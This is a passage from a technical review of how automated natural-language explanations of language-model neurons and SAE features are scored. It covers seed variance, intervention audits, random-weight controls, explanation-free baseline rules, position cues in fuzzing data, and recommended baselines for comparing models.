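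Small models may be especially sensitive to the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the next-token predictions of differently seeded models first became more alike during training, then less alike. The predictions of larger models slowly converged again later in training, but those of smaller models never did. Predictions also converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones. Neurons that respond to rare words might therefore vary most between seeds, but this is a guess, because Fehlauer and colleagues compared predictions rather than neurons.

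*PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine training runs with new seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. Scoring all ten models of one size with the same pipeline would directly measure how much a model-level score varies when only the seed changes.

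If the model-level score has the same standard deviation s across seeds for both designs, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of √2 · s. A gap must then be at least about 2.8 · s to be twice its standard error. The self-ablating model's gap of 0.05 is that large only if s is below about 0.018, and CRATE's top-and-random gap of 0.0046 at twelve layers is that large only if s is below about 0.0016. With five runs of each design, the standard error falls to about 0.63 · s, and a gap of 0.05 would be twice its standard error or more if s were below about 0.04.

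## Testing high-scoring explanations on new text and by intervention

Training each design several times would show whether a gap between two model-level scores is reliable, but not whether the higher-scoring neurons have better descriptions. To find out, researchers have tested high-scoring descriptions in other ways.

The main audit is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which covers OpenAI's results for GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. They drew 300 of these at random and tested whether each neuron fires on the texts that fit its description and on no others. In a second experiment, on a much larger group of neurons, they tested whether changing the activations changes the model's output as the descriptions imply.

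### Firing on texts that fit the description

Huang and colleagues treat a description as a claim about a set of words and phrases. If the description is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron should fire on "2001" and stay silent on "pizza". They built two sets of sentences for each neuron, because there are two ways for the claim to be wrong:

- To find texts that fit the description but leave the neuron silent, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each one.
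- To find texts that activate the neuron but don't fit the description, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fires, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits.

A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and the researchers removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the texts that fitted its description (precision), and the description covered 50% of the texts on which the neuron fired (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information about their neurons, but even the best-scoring ones are often wrong.

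The low precision is unsurprising, since top-and-random scoring rarely includes texts that would show that a description is too broad. The low recall is more puzzling, because the same scoring method is supposed to reward recall. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, whereas a correlation depends mostly on the largest activations. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on five tokens out of 640, 1 on another five, and 0 on the rest. A description that predicts only the five strong firings would have a recall of 0.5 but a correlation of 0.995. Whether that description is bad depends on how much the weak firings affect the model's output.

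The precision figure also depends on how the researchers built the test. Each word on GPT-3.5's list counts equally, however rare it is. One neuron, described as responding to colour-related words, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". That miss would hardly matter in ordinary text, where "magenta" is rare. The test is good at finding the limits of a description, but its error rates differ from those a researcher would see on a random web page.

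Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the explanation score, so an explanation that scores 0.95 is no more reliable than one that scores 0.8. All 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, however, so this result doesn't show that the score is uninformative in general. A sample that included neurons with scores of 0.1 or 0.3 might well have shown a positive correlation.

### What the descriptions got wrong

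Some of the errors suggest a better description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to fire on days that didn't follow "on", so the preposition was evidently part of the trigger. Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced "minor" with "major" and made similar swaps in other sentences. In a manual check of 100 descriptions that had missed some of their neuron's firings, at least six had missed firings on the opposite of the concept they named.

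Most of the missed firings, however, were on texts that were unrelated to the description but had something in common with each other, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron. Rewording a description of a single concept would not fix these misses.

Vague wording caused problems too. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English for writing descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since tried describing features in a structured language.

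### Swapping activations between two inputs

A neuron can fire reliably on place names without the model using it to work out anything about places. The second experiment tests whether the model uses the neuron. For a neuron described as responding to locations, it works as follows:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that GPT-2 XL gets right, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa".
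2. Run the model on another input of the same form, such as "The capital of France is", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the model on the Canadian sentence again, but give the neuron the activation recorded from the French one.
4. See whether the answer changes to "Paris". If it is still "Ottawa", the neuron did not carry the information that the task depends on.

Huang and colleagues devised two tasks for each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names. About 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total, have descriptions involving these concepts. For each task, they used 256 pairs of inputs and calculated the share of pairs in which the output changed as expected.

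They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answers in this way. They therefore also swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer up to all of it, and compared three ways of choosing the group:

- at random
- by explanation score, taking the neurons that the scores most confidently link to the concept
- by activation, taking neurons that fire strongly on the relevant words in the test inputs and weakly on the other words

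Swapping every neuron had an effect on all the tasks, so the test can detect an effect when there is one. The effect was clearest in the first layer, while later layers had an effect only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. Groups chosen by explanation score did about as well as random groups on most tasks. On numbers, they did better than random groups but far worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect. OpenAI's scores would be little better than chance at finding the right neurons for someone who wanted to edit what the model knows about capitals.

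The most successful method also relied only on when neurons fire, so the difference between correlation and causation does not fully explain this result. That method had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, while OpenAI's scores came from general text. But its success shows that the activations contain useful evidence about which neurons matter, and that the descriptions and their scores lose much of it.

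A less worrying explanation for the failure of single neurons is that both inputs in a pair fit the description. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every country name, the swap replaces 5 with 5 and cannot change the answer, even if the description is perfect and the model needs the neuron. To pass, the neuron would have to encode *which* country the sentence mentions, and the description "locations" doesn't imply that it does. Taking the replacement activation from a sentence with no place name would be a fairer test. The choice of inputs does not explain why groups chosen by explanation score did so much worse than groups chosen by activation, since both were tested with the same swap.

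### Replacing real activations with simulated ones

OpenAI's own intervention test, ablation scoring, puts the neuron's simulated activations into the subject model in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, averaged over tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. D(mean) is the same quantity when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. If D(mean) is 0.010 and D(simulated) is 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6.

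Ablation scoring penalises errors of scale, which correlation misses. Simulated activations that are ten times too large have the same correlation as correct ones, but they would disrupt the model. Unlike correlation, ablation scoring also penalises an error more on a token where the neuron strongly affects the prediction than on one where it has no effect.

Correlation was nevertheless a reasonable substitute for ablation scoring. This is compatible with the swap experiment because swapping and ablation scoring measure different things. For the neuron that fires on full stops and may signal a coming capital letter, a simulator given only "fires on full stops" can predict the activations almost perfectly. Replacing the real activations with those predictions barely changes the model's output, so the ablation score is close to 1, even though the description doesn't mention capital letters.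 If the simulated activations equal the real ones, the ablation score is 1 whatever the neuron does. A high score therefore shows that the description predicts the neuron's activity where it matters to the output, but not that the description identifies the neuron's effect.

The ablation score also divides by the size of the neuron's own effect. If both divergences in the example above were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0.6, although the neuron would hardly influence the model. A swap test would correctly show how small that influence is.

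Replacing one neuron at a time also does not show how errors add up. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced a whole layer of Pythia-160M. They trained a transcoder to stand in for the sixth MLP layer. It has 32,768 units, of which 32 are active on any token. Llama 3 8B then predicted each unit's activation from a description of the unit. They rescaled the predictions so that each unit would fire about as often and as strongly as it actually does. Even then, Pythia's loss was about the same as when they set the layer's output to zero.

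False alarms were the main cause. Before the rescaling, the simulator was right about 80% of the time when a unit was inactive. With 32,768 units, that means about 6,500 false alarms per token, compared with 32 real activations. Even 99% accuracy would produce more than 300 false alarms. EleutherAI had the same problem with SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, where 90% accuracy on inactive features would produce 13,000 false alarms, compared with about 50 real activations. These units activate much less often than GPT-2 XL's neurons, so the numbers don't apply directly to those neurons. But the experiments show that descriptions can pass tests on individual units and still be far too imprecise to replace a layer.

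### Was the score meant to show causal role?

A defender of explanation scores can reply that nobody offered them as evidence of a neuron's causal role. When OpenAI released the method, it said that the explanations cover only how a neuron responds to text, not the neuron's downstream effects. It also warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation.

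The reply answers the swap experiment but not the first one, which tested whether descriptions predict when a neuron fires. The score is meant to measure this, yet descriptions that scored at least 0.8 had an average F1 of 0.56. Some of that gap comes from weak activations and rare words, but errors like the antonyms and "Facebook" are failures of the kind of prediction the score is supposed to measure.

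*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state without explaining what that state does. The argument concerns a newer method, which turns a model's activations into English and back again, but the paper notes a related weakness in OpenAI's predictive test, which cannot distinguish a description of what a unit responds to from a description of something that tends to occur with it. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) regards tests of whether a description predicts a unit's effect on the output as the most rigorous kind. Someone who wants to find and remove a dangerous behaviour can therefore use a description of when a neuron fires only as a starting point.

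### FADE's four measures

FADE, the four-part framework by Puri and colleagues, measures these kinds of failure separately. Its clarity measure resembles the first half of Huang and colleagues' audit, since both use texts that a language model writes from the description.

Clarity and its counterpart for natural text, responsiveness, are both equal to |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a text containing the concept activates the unit more than a text without it. A clarity of 0.67 corresponds to P of about 0.84. Purity is the average precision of the unit as a detector of the concept. For faithfulness, the researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors while the subject model writes, and a judge counts how often the concept appears. If b is the share of texts with the concept when the unit is at zero, and m is the highest share that any factor produces, then

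faithfulness = (m − b) / (1 − b)

or zero if m is below b. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B with 1,000 SAE features from the same layer, using the same method to describe both.

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The neurons are less pure, which fits the view that they are more polysemantic. The SAE features have lower clarity because their descriptions are often close to the right concept but not precise enough for a model to write text that activates them. A single explanation score would mix these two problems, even though a more precise description could fix only the low clarity.

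The gap in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the two rows come from different interventions. The researchers scale the highest observed activation of an SAE feature, but for a neuron they scale whatever activation it has on a random text. A neuron that is nearly inactive on that text stays nearly inactive after scaling, so its faithfulness will be close to zero whatever it does when it fires. The measure also misses neurons that suppress a concept. Still, Gur-Arieh and colleagues held neurons at a high activation in their output test, and descriptions based on activating texts did little better than guessing there too.

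Another reply to the audit is that GPT-4 was an early explainer and today's models would do better. They probably would on the first experiment. When Puri and colleagues changed the explainer for SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o in the FADE study, clarity rose from 0.50 to 0.61 and purity from 0.66 to 0.73, while faithfulness stayed at 0.17. A stronger explainer can find a more exact pattern in the activating texts, but those texts contain little evidence of what the unit does to the output. Descriptions based on the tokens that a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness in the study.

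### Circuits made of individual neurons

Huang and colleagues also concluded that individual neurons may be the wrong unit to explain. They trained linear probes to recognise the described texts from the activations of one or more neurons. With one neuron, the probe's F1 was 0.60 if the neuron was chosen for its description and 0.29 if it was chosen at random. With 16 neurons, the figures were 0.73 and 0.69. Almost any 16 neurons in a layer contained enough information to recognise the concept, which suggests that the model represents it across many neurons.

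A model may not rely on all the neurons from which a concept can be read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that Llama 3.1 8B needs for a task. One task is to prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller than those made of neurons.

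Earlier comparisons favoured SAE features partly because they used the wrong baseline. They used the coordinates of the MLP's *output*, where the matrix W₂ has already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from output coordinates were about 100 times larger. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution removed the rest of the SAE features' advantage.

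Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron in layer 23 by scaling its activation by factors between 0 and 2 while the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron's automatic description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals, which fits this role well.

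Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but the two studies differ in many ways. Arora and colleagues studied Llama, whose neurons are gated and whose descriptions came from a later pipeline, and they scaled activations instead of swapping them. They also searched for neurons that matter to a task and then read the descriptions, whereas Huang and colleagues started from the descriptions. Arora and colleagues' result shows that a neuron can have both an important role and a fitting description, but not that a high explanation score is a good way to find such neurons.

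Small circuits are good evidence against dismissing neurons as a unit of analysis, but they don't show that neurons with low explanation scores are easy to understand. A neuron that fires on plural nouns, chemical formulas and French would probably get a low score, since no short description covers all three. In a test made up of sentences like "The parents are", only its response to plurals would matter, and it could be an essential part of a small circuit. The neuron would be easy to interpret on that task but still polysemantic across ordinary text.

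Most neurons in the circuits also lacked helpful descriptions. For the question about Dallas, the automatic search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These formed six groups, with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and scaling five of the six changed the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues say their method still needs better automatic descriptions. A low explanation score is therefore a poor reason to ignore a neuron, since a model may depend on neurons for a task that the explainer failed to describe.

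## Scores obtained without an explanation or without a trained model

An average explanation score of 0.2 means little unless we know what the same pipeline would give if there were nothing to understand. To find out, researchers run null controls, in which they remove something the score should depend on and check whether the score falls. One control replaces the subject model's learned weights with random numbers. Others remove the description, either by giving the simulator a different neuron's description or by predicting activations with a fixed rule that uses no text.

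### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the running vector at many layers in five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
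- a copy with random weights, in which each matrix has the same mean and variance as the trained one
- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model
- the trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token appears

In the fresh-vector version, the word "record" enters the model as a different vector each time, so no feature can respond to it consistently. Heap and colleagues expected features from this version to score no better than chance.

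Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE. The descriptions were tested with fuzzing and scored by AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random-weight versions overlapped, while scores for the fresh-vector version stayed near 0.5. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the random-weight versions scored somewhat lower than the trained version.

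The paper also gives scores for individual, randomly chosen features. For each version, the table shows the average over four of these features, two from layer 12 and two from layer 16 of the largest model. Token entropy, which is low for a unit that responds to few tokens, is calculated from the texts that activate each feature most.

| Version | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.91 | 0.39 |
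| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Fresh random vector for every token | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Four features are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they follow the pattern of the full results, in which the trained and random-weight versions have similar scores but very different entropies.

Entropy separates the trained model from the random-weight models because features in the random-weight models mostly respond to one or two tokens. One fires on the word "record" and scores 0.97. Such features are the easiest to describe, and a model doesn't need training to have them. In the trained model, entropy rises from layer to layer as features respond to more varied text, but in the random-weight models it doesn't. The trained model also has features with both high entropy and high scores, such as one for the beginnings of surnames that scores 0.90. In the random-weight models,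 features that respond to more tokens tend to score worse.

### Why random weights leave something to describe

Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that random layers preserve it. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few active features out of many, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by any matrix W gives

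Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE trained on the new vectors can therefore look for the same features in new directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in small simulations, data passed through a random two-layer network still looked sparse.

The random network may also create some of this structure. When Heap and colleagues fed it unstructured noise, an SAE could represent its output almost as sparsely as its output for structured data. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. The fresh-vector version has trained weights but still scores at chance, which suggests that consistent tokens are important.

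Fuzzing scores rose with model size in both the trained version and the random-weight versions, so a larger model's higher score does not necessarily come from anything it learned. The SAEs also grew with the models, which may explain the trend if larger SAEs have more specific features.

The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, some SAEs had twice as many features as the running vector has dimensions, with only four active at a time. They were clearly worse at reconstructing activations than SAEs with 64 times as many features as dimensions, but their features scored about as well.

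Automated scores sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that the scores separated the two well in a one-layer transformer. This is consistent with the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small Pythia models. In another study that Heap and colleagues discuss, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a transformer trained on chess games than in a random one. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to a single token, so the input contains less ready-made structure for a random network to pass on.

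### From SAE features to neurons

All of these scores are for SAE features, so the result doesn't carry over directly to neurons. An SAE is trained even when the subject model is not, and its training selects for rarely active directions in the activations. A neuron in a random model is untrained and computes a random weighted sum of its inputs, so with GELU it would probably respond weakly to a jumble of unrelated words. We would expect it to get a low explanation score, but Heap and colleagues didn't score any neurons.

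An untrained sparse model could score higher than an untrained GELU model. If a top-k rule lets only 8 of 8,192 neurons fire at once, each neuron fires only on the tokens that best match its random weights, and for some neurons those may be a few similar words.

The closest evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026). They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but froze parts of the SAE at random values. In one version they froze the encoder, the weights that determine what each feature responds to, so training could change only the threshold for firing and the directions the features write to. Such an SAE resembles a very sparse MLP layer with random input weights, except that it reads the activations of a trained model. GPT-4o mini described 200 features and, for each feature, judged whether each of 100 texts would activate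 it, half of which did. Its accuracy was above 0.7 for about 30% of the features, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues put more emphasis on another version, whose features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. In that version, the directions that features write to had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. But an explanation score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder was free to learn. The constraint on the directions is also loose, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training. The score of 0.88 shows that explanation scores reveal little about whether an SAE has found the right directions, but not that features with random firing patterns are nearly as easy to describe as learned ones. The frozen-encoder result suggests that most are not.

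### Rules that never read the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026) obtains scores for a trained model's neurons without using descriptions of them. It uses 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, which includes GPT-4's description of each neuron, the top-and-random texts, and the true and simulated activations. GPT-4's simulated activations have an average score of 0.160.

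OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Using this order, a rule without any explanation can predict an activation of 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 on every token of the rest. This rule scores 0.227 on average and beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. It requires no fitting, but its author thought of it after looking at the data, which may inflate its score a little.

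An oracle that is given the true average activation of each text and predicts that value for every token in it scores higher still, at 0.288. This is the highest possible score for predictions that don't distinguish between tokens in the same text.

These results show that a method much cruder than predicting which tokens activate a neuron can score well on this data. GPT-4 could not have used the rule, because the simulator never saw the order of the texts.

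### Splitting a score into two parts

A pooled score rewards both telling texts apart and finding the right tokens within a text. To separate the two, let a and s be the true and simulated activations of a token, as before, with overall averages ā and s̄. Let A and S be the averages over the token's own text. Each activation then differs from the overall average for two reasons:

a − ā = (a − A) + (A − ā)

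The first term is the token's difference from its text, and the second is the text's difference from the whole set. The simulated activations split in the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives four products for each token, but two of them cancel. Within any one text, A − ā and S − s̄ are constants, while the differences a − A and s − S each add up to zero. This leaves

Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) = Σ(a − A)(s − S) + Σ(A − ā)(S − s̄)

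After dividing both sides by √[ Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² ], the left side is the explanation score and the right side is a within-text part plus a between-text part.

In this example, two texts have four tokens each. The neuron's true activations are (0, 6, 2, 0) in the first and (0, 0, 0, 0) in the second. Three simulators all predict zeros for the second text but make different predictions for the first.

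| Prediction for the first text | Between-text part | Within-text part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

The first simulator uses only the fact that the first text is active, yet it scores 0.50. The second correctly locates the strongest activation, and most of its score comes from within the text. The third makes its highest prediction on a token where the neuron is inactive, but its score is still positive because it identifies the right text.

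The oracle's score follows from the same split. If every prediction is constant within its text, the within-text part is zero. The highest possible score is then

η = √[ Σ(A − ā)² / Σ(a − ā)² ]

which is the square root of the share of the variance that lies between texts. In the example, η = √(8/32) = 0.5, so the first simulator did as well as possible without distinguishing tokens.

The between-text part of the score can still reflect information in the description. If the description is "cricket", a simulator that predicts moderate activity throughout a match report and none in a recipe has used the description. But the description may not be enough for it to predict whether the neuron fires on players' names, on match scores or on the word "wicket".

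### A newer scorer on OpenAI's benchmark

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* also ran Jev, a commercial model released in 2026 that gives probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev received GPT-4's descriptions for the same 400 neurons and rated each token on a ten-point scale. Its average score was 0.197, against 0.160 for GPT-4, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. The author had fixed this comparison in advance, after a pilot with 40 neurons.

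Telling texts apart accounts for 0.027 of the 0.037 lead, and the within-text part accounts for the other 0.010. The Spearman correlations, 0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4, are too close to separate the two. Jev had access to the whole text, whereas GPT-4 predicted each activation from the tokens up to that point. However, hiding the later tokens from Jev barely changed its score on a sample of 100 neurons. Jev may also have been trained on the benchmark, because OpenAI's data have been public since 2023 and Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data.

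Both scorers fall short of the oracle's 0.288. In a shuffled-explanation control, each neuron received a description written for another, and Jev's average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. The correct description gave a higher score for 334 of the 400 neurons. Nearly all of Jev's score therefore depends on having the right description, even though a rule with no description can score higher on the same data.

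Shuffling descriptions among neurons tests whether a scorer uses them, while an explanation-free rule tests how good a score someone could get without a description. Neither test shows whether the neuron represents anything the model has learned. For example, the feature for "record" in a random transformer would easily pass the shuffling test, because a description of some other word would predict its activations badly.

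### Cues in fuzzing data

A rule that ignores the explanation can also score well on fuzzing. Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing runs for SAE features in GPT-2 small, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined 500 of these features chosen at random. The pipeline had trimmed 91% of the activating texts so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so the study reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks on inactive texts were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880.

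Another rule only counts the marks. It scores 0.969, because inactive texts carried 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. EleutherAI's current code no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive texts, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. The code also uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's examples and the test examples, so ten of the 50 activating test examples for each feature had already appeared in the explainer's prompt.

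The language models showed little sign of using the middle-token cue. For each scorer, the middle token was unmarked in eleven active texts, so a scorer following the cue would have answered no to these. Each scorer correctly answered yes to nine or ten of them. Eleven texts are too few to settle whether the scorers use the cue, and it is still unknown whether they respond to the number of marks.

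### Does the position cue change rankings?

A cue that raises every score equally would not change how the features rank. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested whether the cue affects the ranking, using a criterion fixed before the analysis. Jev scored 49 SAE features on Neuronpedia's centred texts and again on 64-token passages cut from ordinary web text at random positions. If the cue determined the ranking, the scores on the centred texts should follow how well the middle position alone predicts each feature. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.51, but the scores on the centred texts correlated more strongly with Jev's scores on the ordinary passages, at 0.73. The test therefore did not show that the cue reorders features.

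The test was not sensitive enough to rule out a smaller effect. In simulations with made-up rankings, it began to detect a problem only when the cue contributed about 60% of the ranking. It also compared features within a single SAE, whereas a comparison between models depends on average scores, which clearly differed between the two sets of texts. Jev's average was 0.478 on the centred texts and 0.331 on the ordinary passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the passages. The passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the position cue may account for only part of the drop.

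Jev passed the controls on the ordinary passages. It scored 0.331, of which 0.285 came from the within-text part. With shuffled descriptions it scored 0.013, and the best rule that predicts the same position for every feature scored 0.015. Better test data can therefore produce both a low baseline and a genuine score.

Scorers trained for the task also need to be compared with a copy trained without descriptions. The study trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a feature, and the model scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained with every description left blank scored 0.438, or 83% as much, because it could learn where activations usually fall. Leaving the descriptions blank only at test time would have hidden this, since the model trained with descriptions then kept just 12% of its score, probably because it had never seen a blank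 one. The fine-tuned simulators that some groups now use could also get much of their score from learning where activations usually fall.

### Baselines for a comparison of two models

The random-weight control matters when ranking architectures because their scores can differ before training. Suppose a sparse model scores 0.30 and an ordinary one 0.25, but untrained copies of them score 0.18 and 0.05. The sparse model's neurons are easier to describe, which may be useful, but its untrained copy already reaches more than half of its score. Its lead would therefore be poor evidence that the design makes what a model *learns* easier to understand.

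Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one is too simple a comparison, because training can replace features for single words with features for ideas that take longer to describe. A good model could therefore score below its untrained copy. Reporting token entropy beside the score would help detect this, as it did for Heap and colleagues.

The text-level baseline can also differ between models, because it depends on how often neurons fire. Suppose an on/off neuron fires in five of the ten 64-token texts in a top-and-random set. Then η is 0.43 if it fires on 20 tokens in each of those five texts, but 0.09 if it fires on one token in each. A simulator that identifies the active texts, but not the active tokens within them, could therefore score almost five times as high on the denser neuron. An activation function that makes neurons sparser removes much of this text-level score, so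 the sparse model may score lower even if the simulator finds individual tokens equally well in both.

Comparing only the within-text parts does not fully solve this, because their ceiling, √(1 − η²), also varies between neurons. The correlation between the within-text differences, a − A and s − S, is a better measure. In the example with two texts, the second simulator has a within-text part of 0.625 but a within-text correlation of 0.83. On OpenAI's benchmark, this correlation averages 0.165 for Jev and 0.143 for GPT-4. The correlation still depends on activation density, so the two models' firing rates still need to be matched.

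The shuffled-explanation control should use descriptions from the same model, and preferably from the same layer. If two models score 0.20 and 0.25 with the correct descriptions but 0.02 and 0.08 with shuffled ones, the second model's lead is at least as large with the wrong descriptions. Its activations may simply be easier to guess, for instance because they usually fall on nouns.

Zhang and Wang likewise hold that an explanation should predict a feature's behaviour on new text better than an uninformative baseline does. A paper that ranks two models should therefore report, for each model:

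- the average score with the correct descriptions and with shuffled ones
- the best score of any explanation-free rule on the same texts
- the text-level ceiling η and the within-text correlation
- the score of an untrained copy, with the same pipeline and sampling rule

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recommends cutting texts at random positions. For fuzzing, it also recommends giving inactive texts the same pattern of marks as active ones, so that a rule based only on the marks would be right half the time. The study derived this fuzzing remedy mathematically but did not test it. It also warns against omitting the start-of-text marker used in the SAE's training. Recomputed activations for GPT-2 small had a typical correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values without the marker, compared with 0.98 when it was included.

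Other tests of SAEs also give different results on repeated runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin rescored the same SAE with different seeds on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. Two of the tests failed this or other reliability checks badly enough that Chanin advises against using them.

Shuffled descriptions require a second run of the simulator, and an untrained copy requires a second run of the whole pipeline. The fixed rules, η, and the within-text correlation need no further calls to a language model. Anyone with the saved true and simulated activations can calculate them, including for scores published years ago.
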